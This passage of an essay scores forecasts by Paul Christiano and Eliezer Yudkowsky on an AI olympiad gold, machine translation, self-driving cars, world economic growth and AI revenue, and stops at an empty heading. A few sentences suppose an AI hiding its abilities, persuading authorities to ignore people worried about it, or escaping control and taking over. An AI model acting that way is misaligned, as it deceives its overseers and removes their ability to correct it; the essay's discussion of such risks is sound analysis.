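The way they found the question also favoured Yudkowsky. Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, thought that people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in fields they know, and that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's he disagreed with most. Even so, Christiano wrote before the 2025 contest that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and he did not use the choice of question to explain the result away.

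### Other people's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included a question about an IMO gold. The superforecasters put the probability of a gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and the subject experts put it at 8.6%.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Bits relative to Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
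| Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | 16% | 0.71 | +1.0 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | +0.1 |
| Christiano | 2021–22 | 8% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Metaculus | November 2021 | about 8% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | −1.8 |

The questions differed. The one on Metaculus included the open-source condition, for instance, so its users had reason to give lower probabilities. Even so, Christiano beat the superforecasters, who had the advantage of answering later, by more than he lost to Yudkowsky. He should get some general credit for this forecast, although people usually cite it against him.

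Yudkowsky's 16% was not especially bold for someone close to the field either. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, based on little more than intuition, and scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky. Another thought that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but he was uneasy about the bet and would have preferred one in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

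### The hardest problem

Christiano's 4% depended on a fixed rule for deciding which problem was hardest. The rule picks problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 is algebra. Otherwise it picks problem 6. He would have liked to choose after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

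In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 6, which neither company's model solved.

The 2024 contest is harder to score. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two of its systems solved four problems for 28 points, one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Problem 6 that year was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve.

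But the students found problem 6 hardest. Only five of the 609 contestants solved it, and AlphaProof solved it too. If Christiano had specified problem 6, or whichever problem the fewest students solved, AlphaProof would have met that part of the condition.

AlphaProof would still have missed the time limit. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), it took minutes to solve one of its three problems and up to three days to solve the others. Neither account gives a time for problem 6, but *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that for the most difficult problems AlphaProof generates and learns from millions of variants before solving the original, and describes the 2024 performance as the product of "multi-day computation". Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, so it is very unlikely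 to have been the one solved in minutes. Christiano therefore loses on his 4% only if a scorer both changes the rule and drops the time limit.

He was right that hard combinatorics problems would remain too difficult for AI, but wrong about how an AI might win gold anyway. He had mainly worried about a more traditional theorem prover winning by luck in a year when 28 points were enough. Instead, two language models scored 35. In 2022 one of his readers, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of another olympiad, had told him that winning gold was much easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem. The reader gave the example of the 2015 contest, where a specialised program might score 35 on the five easiest problems while the sixth, in combinatorics, remained far beyond it. In 2025 both language models earned their 35 points on the five easiest problems and failed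 to solve the sixth, which was again in combinatorics.

Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano's success there earns no bits. The missing probability also makes Yudkowsky's bit for gold less certain. If any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold, Christiano's numbers imply a 4% chance of what actually happened, a gold without the hardest problem. Yudkowsky still earns one bit if he would have given the hardest problem 8%, which leaves 8% for that outcome, but he earns nothing if he would have given it 12%, which leaves only 4%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky put more weight on AI jumping straight past human level, which would suggest the higher figure, but nobody established what Yudkowsky's probability was.

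Companies claimed perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, which would include the hardest problem however "hardest" is defined. This does not change the scoring, because the forecasts covered only 2022 to 2025.

### What a gold medal measures

Christiano wrote in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. He also expected to raise his probability of a hard takeoff, though by somewhat less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. He would also take the loss as a sign that he was too confident in general.

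In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could reliably say what AI won't do more than about two years ahead, and he asked how much warning Christiano expected to get. The gold medals came three years and eight months later, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt quite well.

The result is much weaker evidence about continuity. Christiano noted in advance that theorem proving had no trend line to extrapolate and had never attracted much investment, so a surprise there would hardly test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He also thought an IMO gold could come well before AI had a massive economic impact. Given this, his planned increase in the probability of a hard takeoff, from 30% to 50%, looks too large. After the gold medals, one commenter admitted to having lost track of what the disagreement had been about.

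Progress toward gold looks fairly gradual. DeepMind's systems came within a point of gold in 2024, but they needed days of computation, and people had to translate the problems into formal language. A year later, a DeepMind model read the problems in English and finished within the time limit. The method had changed, but DeepMind had already tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising. Two companies reached the same score in the same week. This fits Christiano's picture, in which a weaker version comes first and no single group is far ahead. It can't count much against Yudkowsky, though, because he had described headlines one year and a gold medal the next, and had asked what in Christiano's view ruled that out.

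The strongest case that the medals revealed little is *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved in 2025 had ratings between 5 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50, a rating Chen had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. Google had already announced in May 2025 that a version of its IMO model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest therefore had no problem at the right difficulty to reveal a new ability. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI, since each had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

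The uneven difficulty also means that the medal depended partly on luck. An IMO usually has two hard problems. A model that could solve only the other four would have scored 28, which was not enough for gold in 2024, and the forecast would not have come true.

This doesn't excuse the low forecasts of 2021 and 2022. Epoch AI was comparing the medal-winning models with systems from the previous year or so, while Christiano was forecasting from a time when OpenAI's theorem prover had solved just two IMO problems. Over those few years AI improved at mathematics much faster than he expected. But if the medal-winning models could do little more than the models of spring 2025, the last step to gold was small, as the continuity camp would predict. It is hard to say how abrupt the earlier steps were, because in 2021 there was no trend to measure them against.

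## Scoring the forecasts for 2024 on translation and self-driving cars

Machine translation tests Christiano's views better than theorem proving does, because by 2021 Google and others had been working on it for many years. That November, Yudkowsky asked him whether, in 2024, one could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse "almost seamlessly" through a machine translator. Christiano answered within a couple of minutes and warned that his predictions would be easy to beat because he wasn't thinking hard. He then answered similar questions about Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company.

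Only the driving answers came with probabilities. For translation, Christiano gave his median expectation of how good and how useful it would be. He called his points about Google's lead, price and revenue a "kind of typical sample", meaning one plausible version of 2024, so errors in those points should count against him less.

| Christiano's forecast for 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Live translation as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing at full speed | Right for text, probably right for speech |
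| Not built into standard video calls | Wrong for captions, mostly right for voice |
| Google has a reasonably large lead | Wrong |
| Most translation is free | Right |
| About $0.01 a word at that quality | Too high, by a factor of roughly 100 |
| Total revenue in the tens of millions of dollars a year | Probably too low |
| Tesla has full self-driving (one chance in three) | Did not happen |
| Tesla worth over $3 trillion, if it has full self-driving | Condition not met |
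| Waymo in about half of big US cities, if Tesla fails (10%) | Did not happen |

### How good translation was

Christiano used "better than average" to mean one standard deviation above the average, or better than about 84% of bilingual people if ability follows a bell curve. Someone typing at full speed also has no time to revise.

The best evidence from 2024 is *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), which used a harder standard by comparing machines with professional translation agencies on 11 language pairs, nine of them from English. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

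In four language pairs, the agencies' translations were alone in the top group, leading the best machine by less than two points in Spanish, Japanese and Russian and by almost nine in Icelandic. In four more, they shared the top group with at least one machine. In the remaining three, at least one machine beat them, although Kocmi and colleagues thought the human translations into Hindi, one of those three, were below standard. The machines did better than Christiano predicted, at least for written text in widely spoken languages.

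But the contest may overstate how well machines translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the report on the following year's contest, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". In 2024, one team that contributed extra English–Hindi tests found that every system struggled with poetry, legal writing and conversation, the subject of Yudkowsky's question. Speech was also harder than text, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The best score in each language averaged 90.0 on clips of speech and 93.8 on news.

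Speed was no longer much of an obstacle in speech translation. In January 2024 Samsung launched phones that could translate a call aloud while the two people talked, and in May OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation between English and Italian. Neither the launch nor the demonstration measured translation quality, so the verdict on speech is only "probably right".

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* had already counted a similar forecast, "translate as well as bilingual humans", as achieved after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. A commenter then asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. Quick tests and three people's opinions of their own ability are weak evidence. The 2024 contest had about 57,000 ratings of individual passages, so it should count for much more.

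### Video calls, prices and revenue

Christiano thought translation would stay out of ordinary video calls because the user experience would be "too much of a pain". By 2024 Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet all offered live translated captions, usually on paid plans. Counting captions seems fairer because his main forecast was about written output, and if they count, he was wrong. His forecast does better if only spoken translation counts, because Microsoft did not announce it for Teams until November 2024, nor Google for Meet until 2025. But Skype had offered spoken translation since the mid-2010s, so even then he is right only if "standard" is read to exclude Skype.

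Christiano's price was much too high. Kocmi and colleagues estimated that translating their whole test set cost $32 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model from the AI company Anthropic, and $240 with OpenAI's GPT-4. The set contained roughly 420,000 words of source text, counting each text once for every language it was translated into, so the price was about $0.0001 a word for Claude and $0.0006 for GPT-4. Live speech costs more. But Christiano had said that the first way to improve his answer would be to check the economics, and he could have found the problem in 2021 by checking Google's list price of $20 per million characters, also about $0.0001 a word.

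Revenue is harder to score because Google and Microsoft do not publish what they earn from translation. DeepL, a German company that sells translation to businesses, raised money in May 2024 at a valuation of $2 billion. Even if investors valued it at 40 times its yearly revenue, DeepL was taking in $50 million a year. At less than 20 times, it was taking in more than $100 million, and it was only one of many sellers. So Christiano's figure for the entire market was probably too low, though nobody can say by how much.

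None of these three items helps decide between the camps. Yudkowsky gave no price or date for video calls, and he agreed in advance that translation would earn little profit, either because competition would be fierce or because Google would give it away. But he thought translation could still create "huge amounts of economic value". Revenue figures capture little of the value of a free service, so that claim remains unresolved.

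### Who made the advance

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a real disagreement when they discussed who would build the great translator. Christiano put somewhat more probability on Google's research group and expected the result to "look boring". Yudkowsky spread his probability more widely. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worked on translation worldwide, most of them applying existing techniques to new languages or making tiny changes that beat the previous record by 1.2%.

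Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, must already understand text well enough to produce really good translations, if someone knew how to get them out of it. He added that people can overlook such an opportunity "for arbitrarily long amounts of time". Christiano asked why, in that case, the same neglect would not also slow transformative AI and leave it to Google's boring progress.

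General language models did take the lead in machine translation, about two years after the conversation. Metaculus' question *Will large language models become the state of the art* (2023), on whether they would do so in translation that year, resolved to yes in December 2023. In the 2024 contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group of machines in nine of the 11 language pairs. Its only special preparation for the contest was three example translations in its instructions. GPT-4 was alone at the top in English–Chinese. Spanish was the only pair in which no general model reached the top group, and Dubformer, a dubbing company, won it.

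Google had no large lead. Its general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the top group in six of the ten language pairs it attempted, compared with five for GPT-4 and nine for Claude. Google Translate is harder to place because Kocmi and colleagues hid the names of the four online translation services they included. None of the four reached the top group in more than three pairs, so Google Translate was not ahead if it was among them.

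Things looked similar in early 2026. According to *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a fairly small open model was competitive with Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 across 46 languages. That comparison relied on automatic scores, which deserve some caution because in 2024 a system from the translation company Unbabel came first on such scores in every language pair, but human annotators put it in the top group in only eight.

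Christiano was wrong about the company. Whether he was also wrong about the kind of progress depends on what counts as the field. If the field is translation alone, outsiders with general-purpose models overtook the established leader, which sounds like what Yudkowsky expected. But Christiano had described his boring translator in 2021 as a big language model with extra training on translation, so counting language modelling as part of the field is consistent with what he said before the results. Language modelling was already one of the more crowded areas on his list, and the companies that won were among the largest in it. Their models also descend from the transformer, which came from Google.

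Christiano's recipe was only partly right. It included several stages of training specific to translation, and Unbabel won its eight language pairs with a language model adapted in roughly that way. But Claude, a general assistant, won more pairs. (Anthropic does not publish its training data, so Claude may have learned from a lot of translated text.) Yudkowsky's guess that general understanding would carry over to translation was closer to what happened.

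Translation improved largely as a by-product of spending on models meant to do many other things, a cause neither man quite described. Yudkowsky's account would suggest that someone finally noticed a neglected market, and Christiano's that translation's profits attracted more research. Translation researchers adopted the new models quickly once they existed, which counts against "arbitrarily long". Most of the 28 teams in the 2024 contest used one somewhere in their system.

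Yudkowsky should get a small amount of credit for doubting that Google would lead. Neither man gave a probability, but Christiano guessed that on questions about where AI's value would come from, Yudkowsky would lose only "like 10-20% each time". Suppose Christiano had put the chance of a large Google lead at 60% and Yudkowsky had put it 10–20% lower, at 48–54%. Yudkowsky would then score 0.2 to 0.4 bits better than Christiano, because Google had no such lead. This is even weaker evidence about takeoff, since the continuity camp generally expects a close race between several large companies.

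We also can't tell from the contest whether quality rose smoothly, because its organisers change the texts every year and changed the scoring method in 2024. Christiano expected no visible jump, and remarked that even the transformer hardly shows on a graph of translation quality over time. Testing this would require the same judges to score systems from many years on the same texts.

### Tesla and Waymo

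Tesla was already selling a product called Full Self-Driving in 2021, so the name isn't enough to score the forecast. Yudkowsky asked whether Tesla would "crack" self-driving cars, which most naturally means that the car no longer needs a person watching the road. At the end of 2024 the car still needed one, and Tesla had added the word "Supervised" to the product's name.

Waymo was carrying paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but its public service covered parts of only three of the twenty largest US cities (Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles), far fewer than half.

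Christiano's Tesla forecast earns a Brier score of 0.11, and his Waymo forecast earns 0.01. Together, the forecasts implied a 60% chance that neither company would reach his threshold, which is what happened. This is a respectable but not outstanding result. Someone who had given Tesla only a 10% chance would have beaten him by about 0.4 bits on that question.

He also seems to have had the two companies in the wrong order. He thought Tesla solving the problem was about five times as likely as Waymo reaching half the big cities without Tesla (33% against about 7%), but Waymo got well ahead by adding one city at a time. This is only a mild criticism, because the two thresholds are not equally demanding and he had said he didn't know whether the numbers made sense.

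Yudkowsky had also asked whether Waymo would beat Tesla and make Tesla's share price "crater". Waymo pulled ahead, but Tesla finished 2024 worth about $1.3 trillion, slightly more than at the time of the conversation. Neither that question nor the one about a $3 trillion Tesla was a forecast, and Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for driving. The results therefore earn neither man any bits and only test Christiano's skill as a general forecaster.

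Yudkowsky's earlier claim that a nearly complete self-driving car would have almost no economic value is a better test of the two views. In April 2024 Tesla cut the US price of its supervised system to $8,000, or $99 a month, and some owners paid it, so an imperfect system was worth something, as Christiano would expect. But owners still had to watch the road, so the system replaced hardly any drivers and lacked most of the value that people had hoped for. Waymo's cars did replace drivers, and its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 by the end of October. This looks more like gradual growth than a threshold, although the growth came only after the cars could operate without a driver.

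In January 2026, Tesla began carrying some passengers in Austin without an employee in the car, and Waymo opened to the public in Miami. Both companies were still well short of what Christiano had described for 2024.

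## Scoring the prediction about world output

In 2018, Christiano predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling.

World output must grow 100% to double in one year, 41% a year to double in two, 19% a year to double in four, and 9% a year to double in eight. At 3% a year, close to the recent rate, it doubles in about 23 years.

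"Slow" is therefore a misleading name for the takeoff Christiano expects. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years, so Christiano's would be moderate. Christiano said he meant the threshold for a fast takeoff to be quicker than historical precedent, except perhaps a greatly sped-up agricultural revolution. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which the world economy doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long, and found none since about 3000 BC.

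### Why Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend

In September 2021 Yudkowsky said he mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Christiano looked up the actual rate and found it was 3–4%. Yudkowsky thought world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance.

His main reason was regulation. He said it already took only a day to design a vaccine but years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing. He thought the same of aircraft and medical technology. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI hiding its abilities would also hold growth down.

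Christiano answered by listing things that AI could help make in large quantities, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to let people build them, but he thought it unlikely that all would.

### Growth from 2019 to 2026

Neither doubling has happened. The table uses figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rounded where it says "about".

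| Year | World growth | US growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 3% | about 2.5% |
| 2020 | about −3% | about −2% |
| 2021 | about 6.5% | about 6% |
| 2022 | about 3.5% | about 2.5% |
| 2023 | about 3.5% | about 3% |
| 2024 | 3.3% | about 3% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | about 2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 2.3% |

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) gives the world figure for 2024. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) gives the later world figures and the US forecast, along with 2027 forecasts of 3.4% for the world and 2.3% for the US. The World Bank weights countries differently and usually gets world growth about half a percentage point lower, but this doesn't affect the test.

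World output grew by roughly 26% over the eight years, about a quarter of the growth needed to double. The fastest four-year growth was about 18%, from 2021 to 2024, and much of that was recovery from the pandemic.

AI has contributed to recent growth, but mostly through companies' spending on building it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That category is broader than data centres, and the calculation doesn't subtract imports, as national accounts do, although much of the equipment comes from abroad. The Straits Times reports that the IMF expects the large import content of AI investment to offset its boost to the US economy. Even the full 92% would amount to little more than one percentage point of annual growth.

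The effect of people using AI to produce more is smaller still. According to China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), the IMF noted that AI clearly speeds up particular tasks but has had limited effect on economy-wide figures. In the IMF's optimistic case, with more AI building and larger, earlier productivity gains, world output in 2029 was only 0.6% higher than in its main forecast. That is about 0.2 points of extra growth a year, whereas doubling output in four years would need about 16.

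Taiwan's economy stands out. The IMF forecasts that it will grow by 10.7% in 2026, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026), and that rate would double output in under seven years if it lasted. But Taiwan makes the chips that AI companies buy, and it accounts for only around 1% of the world economy. Rapid growth in a country that supplies AI companies also fits Yudkowsky's view, since he granted in 2021 that very large spending on AI research could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output, which would be less than 1% of the total.

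### Christiano's offer to bet on growth

The test is unresolved. Ordinary growth so far is little evidence for either side, because Christiano also expects ordinary growth until AI can do a large share of the world's work.

Christiano gave one probability that helps measure the difference. He offered Yudkowsky a bet with a 25% chance that, before 2045, the world would have four consecutive years of real growth above 10%. Both men would have to agree that the growth came from automation rather than, for example, recovery from a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, so this is a much lower bar than a four-year doubling.

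Yudkowsky gave no figure of his own, so this estimate uses a guess by a participant in the online debate that he put about 5% on a soft takeoff. Suppose each man spread his probability evenly over 2022 to 2041, the 20 years in which such a run could begin. Christiano would then have given a 6.25% chance that a run would start by the end of 2026, and Yudkowsky 1.25%. No run has started, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9875 to 0.9375, or about 0.07 bits in Yudkowsky's favour. The true value is probably smaller, because Christiano surely thought a run was likelier to start in the 2030s than in the early 2020s. For comparison, the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad provided one bit of evidence before any discount.

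Someone who expected the world to end by now should also lose a little credit, but for misjudging when powerful AI would arrive, which is a separate question from whether it would arrive abruptly.

The offer was a poor one for a pessimist. Christiano would collect after four years of fast growth. Yudkowsky would collect early only if the end looked too close for four such years to fit in, for example if output rose 50% in a year after rising less than 10% the year before. He would then have very little time to spend the money. He would also win if there had been no fast growth by 2045, but he hardly expects that to happen. Christiano admitted that the arrangement was unsatisfying. A bettor can pay a pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky must repay as $200 plus inflation if humanity is still around in 2030. Paying in advance gives the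 pessimist time to spend the money, but nobody can credit him with a correct forecast before the outcome.

In August 2026 five people agreed on a growth bet that avoids some of these difficulties. Under the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet is worth taking for them if they put the chance of winning above 20%. Growth is measured from the highest level that output per person had reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Yudkowsky had asked for the same protection in 2021.

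This bet is much better specified than Christiano's, but it separates the two camps badly. Someone who expects normal growth followed by sudden catastrophe would have to side with Moll, alongside people who expect nothing dramatic from AI. A single year of 15% growth would also not show whether a four-year doubling or a one-year doubling comes next.

### Kokotajlo's argument against using GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic output, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), is the wrong thing to watch. He starts from the premise that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come well before any visible disaster.

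His next premise is that faster growth results from AI's abilities after a delay. He can think of little else that would speed up the world economy in the next twenty years. The delay is well supported. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganisation, which can lower output before raising it. If AI follows the same pattern, we can learn even less from ordinary growth in 2026 than the calculation above suggests.

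Kokotajlo then argues that the point of no return also follows from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay. An AI that costs a million dollars a day could be worth it as a political faction's secret adviser, while automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers. Building robots and factories takes years, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two. Rival powers might also keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it. An AI might not even need to take power if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the people worried about it.

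Kokotajlo concludes from these premises that the two events could easily be years apart in either order, and that anyone who expects them together has to explain why. Christiano's explanation, as Kokotajlo reports it, is that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions exist. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. The explanation seems plausible for software but is weaker for anything that needs new factories or a regulator's approval, which makes up a large part of world output.

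Kokotajlo also cited the example of European powers, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, though world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on his essay objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times if it had held from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas standard estimates are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo replied that world growth had been as fast in some earlier centuries, but he accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought.

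Kokotajlo also argues against using world output to define takeoff speed. In one of his scenarios, people see AI coming for years, many companies have it, and smaller accidents serve as warnings, yet growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30% because deployment is slow. In another, a government project suddenly builds a human-level AI and loses control of it, but the AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. He would rather define a slow takeoff by five conditions: smaller failures come first, AI systems are diverse, people are alarmed, progress is spread across many projects, and the world is visibly strange. When asked, he gave a 70% probability of a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense and about 85% by the output test.

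*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the related point that AI could improve steadily while remaining too small a part of the economy to matter until shortly before it takes over. A reply to the post worked through the case where AI can fully replace human labour and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI would have grown from almost nothing to equal human output, and with ordinary growth in human output the economy would already have more than doubled. Christiano's prediction would narrowly hold. If AI output quadrupled each year and human output grew at 3%, the economy would grow by only about 67% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and his prediction would fail. AI progress is equally smooth in both cases, so the test partly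 measures how steep the growth is.

Statisticians' methods can also hide progress. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper to produce and leaves the rest unchanged. The same resources then produce about 1.8 times as many baskets of goods. If that half instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the figure rises only to 2.0.

Kokotajlo is right that nobody should treat ordinary growth as a sign of safety. The test still counts in scoring Christiano, though, because he chose it and stated his own expectation in terms of world output. Kokotajlo's five conditions may be closer to what people care about, but he admits they lack precise criteria, so they need thresholds before anyone can score them.

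### What growth would count as evidence

World growth above 6% by 2030, measured against the previous peak, would begin to favour Christiano. The highest rate he found when he checked in 2021 was 5.5%, in 2006–07. Growth of 10% that clearly came from AI would favour him much more strongly, and Yudkowsky said it would sound like the start of Christiano's scenario. If we assume a probability of 25% on Christiano's view and 5% on Yudkowsky's, four such years in a row before 2045 would give Christiano 2.3 bits.

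Yudkowsky can gain much less from low growth alone. On the same assumptions, he would be ahead by 0.14 bits if no such run had started by the end of 2030, and by about 0.3 bits if none had happened by 2045. He would gain far more if AI could do nearly all cognitive work while the world economy was still growing at 3 or 4%, or if growth jumped from under 10% to 50% in a single year.

The time available for Christiano's sequence also depends on when powerful AI arrives. If output started doubling every two years in 2030, the eight-year doubling would have to run from 2022 to 2029. Output grew by about 18% over the first five of those years, including the forecast for 2026, so it would have to grow by 19% a year from 2027 to 2029. If growth in 2027 matches the IMF's forecast of 3.4%, the required rate for the next two years rises to 28%. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy by the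 early 2030s should therefore expect Christiano to fail at least the eight-year part of his test. He acknowledged a similar possibility in 2021, when he said he would have been wrong if AI overturned everything as early as 2025.

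## Scoring the predictions about revenue, investment and work

AI could change whole industries long before it changes the growth rate of the world economy. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much revenue AI would bring in, how much companies would spend on it, and how much it would change people's work. Their claims are about pre-AGI systems, so we can check many of these claims without waiting for a takeoff.

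### What each side expected

Christiano predicted in a 2018 essay that people would see AGI coming and invest heavily. He argued that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier for an AI that could only transform the world. He reasoned that the earlier AI would have earned its owner enormous profits during those six months.

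Christiano put rough numbers on this in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He guessed that in 2021 the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to be more like trillions by the time things "get crazy". He expected investors to provide most of this in the hope of future profits, but thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

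A week later, Christiano said in Christiano and colleagues that computing hardware, software and the research behind them would probably make up 10–20% of output by the time AI takes over the work of improving AI. He has also said that if takeoff turns out to be fast, he would expect that human investment in AI research never rises above 1% and that AI companies are still only 1% of the economy when takeoff begins.

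Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and he compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations. Christiano thought it was because GPT-3 was "still really dumb", which he considered much more important than its failure to cover every case. If Christiano is right, AI should earn more and more as it gets smarter, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, it should earn little until it can do a whole job without help.

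Yudkowsky also expected the economy not to adopt most of what AI could offer. He could imagine a strange period of perhaps three months or two years with "half-genius systems running around" that would still not be allowed to build houses. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its AI chips, and that programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. She thought huge gains could come entirely from lightly regulated activities that don't deal with the public, such as software and hardware research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Yudkowsky agreed that a much better Codex could be useful in many places. He also suspected, with less confidence, that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much.

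Hanson's claims about automation were less dramatic than Christiano's. In *Testing the automation revolution hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Hanson studied 1,505 expert ratings of how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They found no sign yet of a revolution in the amount or kind of automation. Increases in automation had not predicted changes in pay or employment, so they suggested that workers had little to fear even if a revolution came.

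### Revenue

Yudkowsky was roughly right about GPT-3 itself. In March 2021 OpenAI counted just over 300 applications using the model, and in December 2022 Reuters reported that OpenAI expected revenue of only $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024.

Revenue has since grown far faster than OpenAI expected. The usual measure is the run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year and so exceeds actual yearly revenue when a company is growing. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), OpenAI's run rate was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) puts the latest figure at nearly $70 billion. Anthropic put its own run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts it above $65 billion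 by the end of July 2026, which is about six doublings in 19 months.

Both of the latest figures come from unnamed sources, and the one for OpenAI needs particular caution because The Business Times had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion in August, about six weeks earlier. OpenAI may have grown extremely quickly between the reports, or they may have counted different things. Even with the lower figure, the two companies' combined run rate is above $100 billion, compared with about $30 billion a year for the entire recorded-music industry.

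Programming tools show how this happened. In September 2021 Christiano called Codex "unquestionably a radically better tech demo" than earlier coding assistants, but said it still wasn't useful. He expected coding assistants to start out bad and improve gradually until they sped up programming very significantly. Yudkowsky pointed out that some users already found Codex useful, and predicted that its abilities would jump several times and that outside companies would imitate it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code, its programming tool, had run-rate revenue above $2.5 billion. Each man was right by his own standard, but Christiano's forecast was more informative because it was about usefulness before AGI.

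Yudkowsky's comparison with the 99% self-driving car failed here because mistakes in software are usually easy to find. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and someone who asks for a summary or a draft can correct it, but a driver may have less than a second to notice an error. Yudkowsky recognized that incomplete systems can be valuable in the right surroundings. He imagined building new cities where 99%-complete cars would be the only ones on the road, and he took the absence of such cities as proof that the world would not adapt to AI. But programmers already had surroundings that suited incomplete systems, with automatic tests and a record of every change.

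His broader view did allow for some revenue. He wrote that an industry can make money on the way to AGI "if they can find a niche that isn't too regulated", and gave the example of a superhuman translator that earns a lot for six months. A run rate above $100 billion is very large for a niche, but it doesn't contradict him outright.

### Investment

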